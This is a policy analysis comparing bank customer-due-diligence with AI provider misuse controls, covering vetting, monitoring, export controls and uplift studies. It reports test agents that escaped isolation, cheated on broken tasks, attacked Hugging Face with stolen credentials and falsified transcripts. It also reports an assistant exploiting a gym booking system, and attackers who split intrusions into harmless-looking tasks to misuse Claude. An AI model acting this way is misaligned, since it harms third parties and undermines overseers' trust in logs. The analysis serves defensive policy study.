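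Resale doesn't have to break the third link if the provider plans for it. McCann (2026), in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, describes how OpenAI gives vetted security companies a model tuned for tasks such as testing whether an intruder could get into a network. The companies can use the model in work for their own clients, but they can't hand over access to it. OpenAI doesn't have to judge the clients, because a firm it knows is answerable for each job, whereas a proxy service with 20,000 false accounts gives the provider no such firm.

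### When nobody gave the order

At best, all three links identify the person responsible for an account. In banking, that person has usually also ordered the payment. With AI agents, it is much less certain that this person ordered the action, and the break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example so far.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have, and had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they started looking for ways to cheat. About 700 went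 on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined it anyway.

The agents got in partly by using real Hugging Face users' login credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. Hugging Face's account records would therefore have pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether its own data was affected.

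OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a separate alert prompted its staff to examine the agents' activity. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies solved the case by comparing independent records of the same events, which is also how an investigator follows money from one bank to another.

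Customer due diligence would have caught none of this. The models' user was their own developer, a well-known company with a legitimate reason for the test. It would have passed checks of its identity, owners and record, and its statement of purpose would have been true. Of a bank's controls, only monitoring could have helped. OpenAI's security software did flag suspicious activity on 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to the agents, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

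This may not apply to ordinary customers, because OpenAI believes its product safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. But agents can also exceed their instructions on a small scale. McCann mentions an Australian who asked an AI assistant for a place in a fully booked gym class, and the assistant got one by exploiting a weakness in the gym's booking system. A provider could have known this user's name, address and date of birth and still not known about the exploit.

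This affects how a provider should interpret its own warnings. When the machinery dealer's payments didn't fit its forecast, the bank could reasonably suspect a lie. When an agent's activity doesn't fit what the customer declared, the customer may have lied, or may have no idea what the agent is doing. Either way, the provider has good grounds to stop the agent, but much weaker grounds to accuse the customer. What the customer owes the victim is a separate, unsettled question. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and notes that the incident is likely to raise questions about liability.

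Agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record by making it look as though they had run a different command. All the cases it saw were minor. The figure is approximate because METR's three investigators had six days on site and read more than a thousand very long transcripts largely with the help of AI agents, which they call often unreliable. A bank's customer, by contrast, can't edit the bank's ledger. A provider that wants to rely on its logs of agents' actions should keep those logs where the agents can't reach them.

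Banks are starting to face the same difficulty with agents that manage customers' money. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov proposes that banks link every agent to a verified customer, record what the customer has allowed it to do, and keep monitoring it. The record of permissions is the most useful addition, because it lets a bank or a provider distinguish an agent that did what its owner allowed from one that went further.

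Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could hold the proof. But an agent that deals only with software, such as a gym's booking system, probably doesn't have to disclose either.

### Money mules and the limits of deterrence

People who favour the banking model can point out that banks' attribution is far from perfect. Criminals open accounts with stolen identities or pay other people, known as money mules, for the use of their accounts to move funds. Few people conclude from this that banks should stop checking identities. A check can deter people who think it might identify them, even if it doesn't identify everyone.

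Tying outputs to verified people is a good but partial answer. A researcher or employee who would have to use their own verified account would be risking their career, and Feldman and colleagues expected their scheme to work best against people acting alone. Identity checks also make false accounts more expensive, but this burdens a proxy service that needs 20,000 of them far more than an attacker who needs only one and can buy or steal it.

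A bank investigating a money mule also has more evidence than an AI provider investigating a stolen account. The police can question the mule, and the bank can see where the money went next. The owner of a stolen AI account may know nothing, and the thief gets the AI's answers directly, so there is no further account to trace. The provider has only the conversation and any technical traces the thief didn't hide.

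Deterrence is even weaker where the law doesn't reach. Anthropic could ban the accounts it attributed to the three Chinese developers and publish the developers' names, but nothing in its description of the case suggests it could do much more. An AI agent has no career to lose, so only its owner can be deterred, and the owner will supervise it more closely only if they expect to be held responsible for what it does.

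### What identity checks do to privacy

People tell chatbots things they would never write on a bank form. The nurse's bank knows that $60,000 came from a law firm after the sale of a late parent's flat. If the nurse was talking to a chatbot at the time, the provider might know about the parent's illness, a quarrel with a brother over the money, and how badly the nurse was sleeping.

On an ordinary account, these conversations may be stored with little more than an email address and payment details. This protects users' identities only weakly, since people often reveal who they are in what they write. An identity check removes even that protection, because anyone who breaks into the provider's systems or obtains its records through a court can then get the conversations together with a confirmed name. Honest users bear most of this risk, because dishonest ones may have given somebody else's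 name.

*Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* (Arlazarov, 2026) argues that companies not involved in carrying out the identity check should receive and store as little identity data as possible. This helps security as well as privacy, because a criminal who steals passport scans can use them to open false accounts. A provider that collects identity documents carelessly can therefore weaken the third link for everyone else.

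A provider could considerably reduce the privacy risk to users by having a separate company check their documents. That company would keep the user's name and give the provider only a reference number and confirmation that the user had passed. An investigator with a court order could still match the two records, though it would take longer. This wouldn't delay suspending an account, because the provider needs a name only when somebody wants to find the person behind the account.

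Asking for identification only where it is needed also helps. Wybitul roughly estimates that even a crude rule covering every query about pathogens would affect fewer than one query in a hundred. A virologist could use a verified account at work and an ordinary one at home, and the provider would have no reason to connect them. But if providers verified everyone to catch the few who ask about dangerous subjects, they would attach legal names to hundreds of millions of private conversations, and a careful attacker could still use a stolen account.

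## Harm that flows from knowledge instead of money

The comparison's third premise is that a bank deals in money, which authorities can freeze and trace. But an AI provider mostly delivers information, which nobody can take back from a person who has read it.

### Why a bank can afford to be late

Money in a bank has one holder at a time. When the machinery dealer sent the $180,000 abroad, its own balance fell by the same amount. The money is also held at a particular bank, which can lose its licence and whose staff will obey a court order. FATF's Recommendation 4 requires countries to let their authorities trace criminal property, freeze it while they investigate, and eventually confiscate it.

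A freezing order would achieve nothing if the dealer could keep a second copy of the $180,000. A court would also have nobody to send the order to if no institution held the money, which is roughly the problem with cash in a suitcase.

The authorities recover only a small share of criminal money, often because it moves faster than the investigation. But the chance of recovering it affects what the law requires of a bank. The dealer's bank could let the payment leave, ask for the invoice, spend a few days looking into it and then file a report. Investigators could still follow the money to the third bank and ask a court there to freeze whatever was left. The crime behind the money has usually happened already (terrorist financing is the main exception), so freezing the money mostly takes away the criminals' profit.

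### A provider that finds out a week later

Suppose a model gives a user a laboratory procedure that the provider would have withheld had it known the user's purpose. Six days later, the provider's offline monitoring links the conversation to several others, and an analyst realises the mistake.

The analyst has no transfer to reverse, because the provider still has everything the user received. Deleting the conversation would destroy the provider's evidence and leave the user's copy untouched. A court could order the user to delete that copy, but nobody could check for others, and the user may remember its contents.

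The analyst can still close the account to prevent further questions and report the user to the police. The report may matter a great deal, because someone who has a procedure may be months away from harming anybody, which may give the police longer to stop the person than they would have to stop a payment. But the police need to know who the user is, and a stolen account doesn't identify the right person.

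The provider's best chance to prevent harm therefore comes before the model answers. A bank can admit a doubtful customer and correct the mistake later, using the customer's transactions as evidence. A provider that admits the wrong virologist has to give out answers to collect such evidence. It has reason to put more of its effort than a bank does into checking users before they get access, and into classifiers that can stop an answer partway through. A classifier is likely to stop more innocent people for each guilty one than a bank analyst would, because it has only seconds and the conversation to work with, while the analyst has days and can ask for an invoice.

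Providers can limit that downside by being strict about only a few topics. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could lead to a catastrophe. Their benchmark has 542 specialist-written questions in three sets. Models should always answer the broadest set, which includes harmless questions about risky subjects. They should answer the middle set, on research with notable potential for misuse, only for verified scientists. Even biosecurity specialists would need vetting beyond ordinary verification to get answers to the narrowest set, which covers matters such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens.

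Marshall and colleagues sort the questions by how much harm the answers could do. A second reason for the strictest level is that nobody can take back an answer. If a verified scientist turns out to be a fraud, the provider can revoke the account, but that person still has everything the model has already explained.

### When the model does the work

A user who runs an agent depends on the provider in a different way, because the agent can keep reading, deciding and issuing commands only while the provider runs the model. If the provider closes the account, the work stops.

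Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

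The attackers had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate alone. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a weakness and preparing a way in, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second.

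Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results.

Over the ten days after the discovery, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans took away labour that would otherwise have required a team of skilled people. A provider has more power than a bank in this respect, because closing an agent's account deprives the customer of the agent's labour, whereas a bank that closes an account normally has to pay out the balance unless somebody has frozen it.

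But the attackers kept what Claude had produced. Claude had documented each intrusion in enough detail for somebody else to take over, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. The victims could end that access by changing passwords and removing accounts the attackers had created, but only if somebody told them to look. Nobody could retrieve the data the attackers had copied. The attackers also kept their framework and could presumably connect it to another company's model.

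The case also suggests that a provider has to act much faster than a bank. An uninterrupted agent that takes four hours for each sequence of discovery and preparation could complete sixty in ten days. Waiting a week for a human analyst's review may be adequate for the dealer's account, but it would let an agent finish most of what its owner wanted.

Still, the banking model fits agents much better than it fits answers. A provider can let a security company run an agent on fairly ordinary evidence of good faith, compare what the agent does with what the company declared, and withdraw access if the two don't match. But the provider would have to be right about the user before giving an answer in the narrowest *BioTIER* set.

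The two kinds of help overlap. An agent may write a program that runs without it, so the user can keep using the program, like an answer, after losing access to the agent. Conversely, a novice in a laboratory may need so many answers that the model is closer to a tutor, and the provider can cut off access before the novice has finished.

### How much do answers help in a laboratory?

The harm from a dangerous answer depends on what the recipient can do with it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available to them. They measure it by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing the results.

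*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

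Four people with a model (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks at the core of the work, compared with five people without one (6.6 percent). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with a model also tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with a model) to 2.62.

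The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for novices with those models, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still be worrying. The planners had expected success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one. So few people in either group finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

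Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was 12 percent without a model and 27 percent with one.

The forecasters had some reason to expect more, because OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But a novice may not know which question to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video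 than from a description.

Participants with access to a model sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, or more than 800 each over the trial. If real misuse took a similar number, a provider would have many chances to notice and cut the user off. But losing access halfway through might not have hindered participants much, because those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The same generation of models made far more difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, where the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no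 AI. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from the models.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's because only 47 participants, who did the programming and longer design tasks, were randomly assigned to work with or without a model. The other ten alternated between the two. The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable, since the first measures correct answers and the second measures finished laboratory work. Together, though, the studies suggest that a model can give a novice most of the knowledge and rather little of the skill.

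Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with biologists who had PhDs but no experience of weapons work. They had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the attempt fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The best plan in the trial had two.

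These groups were small, with twelve people using Mythos Preview and ten using Opus 4.6. An older model, Opus 4.5, had done better than Opus 4.6 in a previous round, with 5.6 errors, though its users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The trend is probably real, but the exact numbers mean little. Anthropic also warns that even with a perfect plan, there would be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because experts find the laboratory work hard too.

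Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the company's judgement about help with novel weapons as much less clear than before, and concludes that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

People with some training may be the most important case for a vetting scheme. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. They are also more likely to have the degree or university post that the scheme looks for. A provider that admits users on their credentials therefore lets in many people who could use the answers, while excluding many who couldn't. Most of those capable users are honest, but the provider can't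 treat a credential as evidence that wrongly admitting someone would be harmless.

### Materials, machines and DNA orders

A defender of the banking comparison can object that an attacker who gets a biological answer usually still has to find a laboratory, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues supplied all of these to their participants, so a real novice would have had more to do.

The most promising place for a later check is DNA synthesis, where a company makes DNA to a customer's sequence. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. The company can compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

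A DNA order resembles a payment in that the seller has a customer, a delivery address and a parcel it can hold back while it asks questions. But once the parcel arrives, the customer can copy the DNA in living cells, so the seller has to decide whether to fill the order before it delivers.

AI somewhat weakens this control. According to Chan and colleagues, screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, which newly designed sequences may not resemble. Customers can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos Preview could design DNA fragments that would get past screening, or fragments that would assemble correctly, but not fragments that reliably did both. That leaves a margin of safety, but it probably won't last through many more generations of models.

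Automated laboratories could weaken the other barrier, the need for skilled hands. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs written by one of OpenAI's smaller models successfully directed a robot to assemble DNA. The provider can stop such work by closing the account only if the robot needs the model to keep monitoring and correcting it, because a finished program, like an answer, remains usable after access ends.

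The objection seems right for biology for now. A provider that wrongly grants access to one virologist has not caused an epidemic, and it would be wrong to run a vetting scheme as though it had. But other companies run the later checks, and they may not know what the customer asked a model.

Cyberattacks don't require physical shipments, so the later controls belong to the people who make and run the software. They have a great advantage because knowledge of a software flaw can lose its value. If a provider realises that its model has revealed a flaw to the wrong user, it can tell the software's maker, who can issue a fix that makes the flaw useless against every machine that installs it. This is the closest equivalent to freezing an account when the harm comes from knowledge, and providers should prepare for it in advance. It works less well for old equipment that nobody updates, and there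 is no equivalent for facts about a biological virus.

### Licences for knowledge

Besides banking, a provider could copy export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. For decades, these controls have covered technical data, such as designs and manufacturing instructions, as well as goods. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

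The timing of export controls suits knowledge better than the timing of bank checks does. An exporter has to work out whether the technology is controlled, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If the rules require a licence, the exporter must get one before sharing anything, and the government doesn't count on recovering the data afterwards. US rules also generally exempt information that is already public, which is sensible because withholding a published paper from one person doesn't protect anyone.

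In June 2026, the US government applied export controls directly to AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers that day to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) identified the Commerce Department as the source of the order.

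The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said that the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security wrote that this type of letter was not new, but that the directive's breadth was unprecedented because it covered every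 foreign national in the world instead of a few named customers.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order shut out a French engineer repairing hospital software in Boston but would have let in any American criminal. It was also hard to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Even a bank's basic check, which collects a name, an address, a date of birth and an identifying number, wouldn't necessarily establish it, since a foreign resident can provide all four.

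A better version would still require permission in advance, but tie it to narrow kinds of knowledge and to the user's purpose, much as *BioTIER* does. It would have to license classes of users, because no government office could license millions of people individually, let alone each of their questions. Some people in the industry would object even to that. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

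On 26 June, the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June, eighteen days after the export control order began, Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted. According to The Jerusalem Post, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for releasing them, and inform it of any malicious activity. These duties are much like a bank's.

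## Low cost of misuse: why amounts and thresholds say little about danger

The comparison's fourth premise is that a bank can treat the size of a payment as a sign of risk. An AI provider also measures how much each customer uses, since it bills by the token, but usage is a poor sign of risk. A dangerous answer can cost only a few cents, and most of a provider's biggest customers are harmless.

### How banks use size

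Banks watch for large sums because most of the criminals they look for want to make money, and bigger crimes usually make more. A cartel that earns $50 million from cocaine has $50 million to hide. McKenzie adds that authorities have historically worried more about cartels and rogue nations than about street crime, so most banks grade risk partly by the size of transactions and customer relationships.

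The simplest way to use transaction size is a fixed threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, even if nothing looks suspicious. FATF's *Recommendation 10* requires banks to carry out their checks even on customers without an account if a single transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros. Such thresholds spare banks a lot of work on small payments.

Criminals can structure their deposits to stay below the threshold, which is a crime in the United States even if the money was obtained legally. Knowt's *Certified Anti-Money Laundering Specialist (CAMS) Study Notes* describes an organiser of money mules who kept cash deposits below $10,000 in an operation that had stolen more than $1.5 million. The organiser was sentenced to 63 months in 2019.

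Depositing $1.5 million in amounts under $10,000 would take more than 150 deposits, and a bank can look for that pattern. *New FATF Insights on Terrorist Financing*, from the Cayman Islands' financial regulator (CIMA), lists frequent foreign-currency cash deposits below the threshold as a warning sign if the customer immediately withdraws the money abroad.

Banks also compare amounts with what they expect of each customer. *Transaction Monitoring Training and Outreach Event* (2023), from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU), discusses a 76-year-old whose only known income is a pension and who deposits €3,000 in cash. The FIAU considers that a single such deposit should not raise immediate suspicion. A bank would presumably become suspicious if the deposits continued, although a restaurant could deposit the same amount every night without being questioned.

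### What $200 buys

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Mythos 5.2, the version for verified organisations, probably costs the same, because *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists a single price for the June versions of both models.

At $40 per million, $200 buys 5 million output tokens, which is about 3.7 million English words, or nearly forty novels. Dangerous help can be far shorter than that. The novices in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models sent more than 800 prompts each over eight weeks. If every answer had been 1,000 tokens long, one person's answers would cost about $32 at the November price, excluding input charges.

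A bank could hardly set a reporting threshold at $32, because nearly every customer would cross it. An AI provider would have the same problem with a similarly low usage threshold. Its heaviest users are mostly people doing long but ordinary work, such as programmers whose agents rewrite old software overnight. An attacker also doesn't need to split up requests to stay under a threshold, as money launderers split deposits, because a dangerous question is already small.

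Spending is an even weaker signal of danger than the number of tokens. Many people pay a flat monthly subscription whether they ask ten questions or a thousand. Prices also change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it said was less than half the price of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The same 5 million output tokens cost more than $500 with Mythos Preview, $250 in June and $200 in November.

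Other discounts affect some kinds of work more than others. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic kept its base price but took 75 percent off the charge for referring back to material the model had already processed. This mainly helps long-running agents, which keep rereading the same material.

Inflation makes a bank's fixed threshold stricter over time because more ordinary payments exceed it. Falling AI prices have the opposite effect on a provider's spending threshold, which would catch less every year unless somebody kept lowering it. A token threshold would not depend on prices, but newer models may need fewer tokens to do the same job.

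### Terrorist attacks that cost less than a used car

Banks already deal with terrorist financing, which is the closest financial parallel to the misuse of AI. The money pays for an attack that hasn't happened yet, and the attack may be cheap, so the amount is a poor guide to the harm.

Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and media reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, the best documented of 110 such cells. Oftedal estimated what each cell spent on travel, training, weapons, bomb materials and other attack needs.

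| Estimated cost | Number of plots |
|---|---|
| Stopped before any spending | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| More than $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. The weapon in the cheapest plot cost as little as £2. The three most expensive were the Madrid train bombings of 2004, a plot against a Christmas market in Strasbourg in 2000, and a bombing campaign in France in 1995 and 1996.

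The estimates are somewhat low, because they leave out food and lodging and count only what the foiled cells had spent before the authorities stopped them. But a sample of well-documented plots probably includes too few cheap, improvised ones. Neither problem seems large enough to change the conclusion, especially since even a $9,000 plot can involve only small purchases.

Nearly half the cells paid for everything themselves, most often from salaries and savings. These cells carried out 53 percent of their plans, compared with 21 percent for cells that received outside money. The difference may have little to do with banks, since self-financed cells were often smaller and so had fewer members who could give them away. But a bank would have had little chance of noticing these cells, because their finances looked ordinary.

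Financial controls that can't detect a cheap attack may still make an expensive one harder to arrange. In Oftedal's figures, outside support for European cells declined after 2001, and Oftedal thinks stricter controls are a likely reason. Almost a third of the cells had trouble raising money, and none of the three most expensive plots was self-financed. For comparison, Levitt (2017), in testimony to the US Congress, put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $500,000.

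The attacks have become simpler since Oftedal's study. FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) reports a trend towards knives and vehicles in place of firearms. It says that the expenses of racially and ethnically motivated attackers rarely differ from normal transactions, so banks often have few or no warning signs. Police find most of the useful financial information after the attack.

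FATF's rules deal with this by letting suspicion override the thresholds that determine which payments get routine attention. Under Recommendation 20, a bank must report a suspicious transaction regardless of the amount, even if the customer only attempted it. Recommendation 10 requires the usual checks whenever a bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, however small the sum.

A bank still needs some reason to be suspicious. FATF suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a customer who starts using prepaid cards or an unemployed person who makes frequent unexplained cash deposits. It also mentions that one of the attackers in a 2019 assault on a hotel in Kenya had sold personal property the day before. These are weak clues. People usually sell their belongings because they are moving house or short of money.

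An AI provider can adopt the same rule, and it usually has better clues because it can read what the customer asked. It can sort requests by subject, as the *BioTIER* question sets do, and give one question about obtaining a dangerous pathogen more attention than a million tokens of fantasy fiction. Subject is a much better substitute for amount in biology than in software, where requests like the one for the backup program are routine.

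### A $100,000 attack on a signature scheme

The amount of use can still help indicate danger, because some dangerous work takes an enormous number of tokens. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a website or document is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

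The model took about 60 hours, working mostly on its own. The researcher supervising it wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mainly helped with project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

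The discovery cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charged its customers, or nearly $1,700 an hour. A second project, in which the model improved an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, cost about the same and produced a billion output tokens, 200 times as many as $200 buys at the November price. If a new customer ran up such a bill in less than three days, the provider would have good reason to ask what the customer was doing.

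An established customer could hide the same work much more easily. A company with 500 programmers who each use $200 worth of tokens a month already spends $100,000 a month. A fixed threshold would flag this company constantly, and a sudden increase might only mean it had started a new project. The provider would do better to compare spending with a forecast, as the machinery dealer's bank did. A hostile intelligence service could submit a high forecast, but it would have to invent a business that plausibly needed so much computing.

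The bill also doesn't show what the work is for. Anthropic's researcher was looking for flaws so that cryptographers could deal with them before anyone relied on HAWK, and the company told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing the attack. Someone planning to exploit the flaw would have spent the same amount on the same calculations.

The expense also doesn't protect anyone for long. At the price of Fable 5.2, a billion output tokens cost $40,000. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools, which the post describes as work especially suited to AI. The post also notes that the finished code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a challenge. The $100,000 paid for the discovery, so a second attacker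 who obtained the method could use it without paying any AI provider.

Spending is therefore most useful for detecting original research and long operations by agents, such as the espionage campaign that sent several requests a second. It is nearly useless for detecting someone who needs only a few answers or reuses another person's work.

### Nine real alerts in a thousand

If a provider can't use amounts to decide which customers to monitor, it has to monitor all of them with software. Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate monitor will then produce mostly false alarms.

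Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to people who want to do serious harm. Its monitor flags 90 percent of malicious accounts and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The monitor would flag 9 of the 10 malicious accounts and about 1,000 of the 999,990 innocent ones, so only about one alert in 112 would identify a malicious account.

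A better monitor would help, but for half its alerts to be correct, it could flag only about one in 111,000 innocent accounts.

Published error rates for real systems are also easy to misread, because many are measured per exchange instead of per account. The improved classifiers that Anthropic tested on its own traffic flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. If false flags occurred at that rate and at random, a user with 1,000 exchanges would have about a 39 percent chance of getting at least one. In practice, false flags depend on what a user asks about, so a virologist may get one every week while someone who asks only about recipes may never get one. A provider that suspended every account after its first flag would lose many of the scientists it most wants to serve.

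A second check can help a great deal if it relies on different evidence. Suppose an analyst reviews the roughly 1,009 flagged accounts, correctly recognises 90 percent of the malicious ones, and wrongly suspects 1 percent of the others. The analyst would then suspect about 8 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones, so nearly half the suspicions would be right. But an analyst who only rereads the conversations that the software flagged may make the same mistakes as the software. For example, a security engineer testing a client's network looks like an intruder to both. The provider could settle the question by calling the client, but only if it knows who the engineer and the client are.

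The provider should also consider what happens to a flagged user. claudefa.st's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when cybersecurity and biology requests triggered Fable 5's safeguards, they were passed to other Claude models, and that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. If the true rate was close to 5 percent, almost all the affected users must have been innocent. Flagging that many innocent users is tolerable when they still get an answer from a different model, but reporting every flagged user to the police would be indefensible.

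### The same monitor in a restricted tier

Now suppose the provider restricts its most dangerous capabilities to a separate tier of 10,000 verified accounts, one of which belongs to a malicious user. The provider uses the same monitor as before.

| | General service | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 10 | 1 |
| Correct alerts, on average | 9 | 0.9 |
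| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 1 in 112 | About 1 in 12 |

This is a valid argument for tiers, but the last row overstates it. Alerts are more reliable in the tier only because the example assumes malicious users are ten times as common there. That is an odd assumption about vetted users, though it could be true, because anyone who wants the restricted capabilities has to get into the tier. If vetting made malicious users as rare in the tier as elsewhere, only one alert in 112 would be correct there too.

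The smaller workload is a more dependable advantage. At half an hour per alert, one analyst would need about thirteen working weeks to review the general service's alerts, but less than a day to review the tier's. The analyst would also have a verified name, an employer and a declared purpose to compare with the conversation. The other 990,000 or more users would not have to provide this information, and a malicious user among them could not reach the capabilities that matter most.

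The calculation doesn't account for attackers choosing which tier to target, and a tier with fewer safeguards is an attractive target for fraud. If five malicious users got into the tier instead of one, the monitor would produce between four and five correct alerts and still about ten false ones. Nearly a third of its alerts would be correct, so the monitor would appear to have improved even though the vetting had got worse. A provider therefore shouldn't judge a tier by the accuracy of its alerts alone.

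The monitor may also miss more than 10 percent of the attackers in the tier. An attacker who has secured a credible institution's backing and presented a plausible research purpose has already shown some skill at deception, and will probably be careful to ask questions that fit that purpose.

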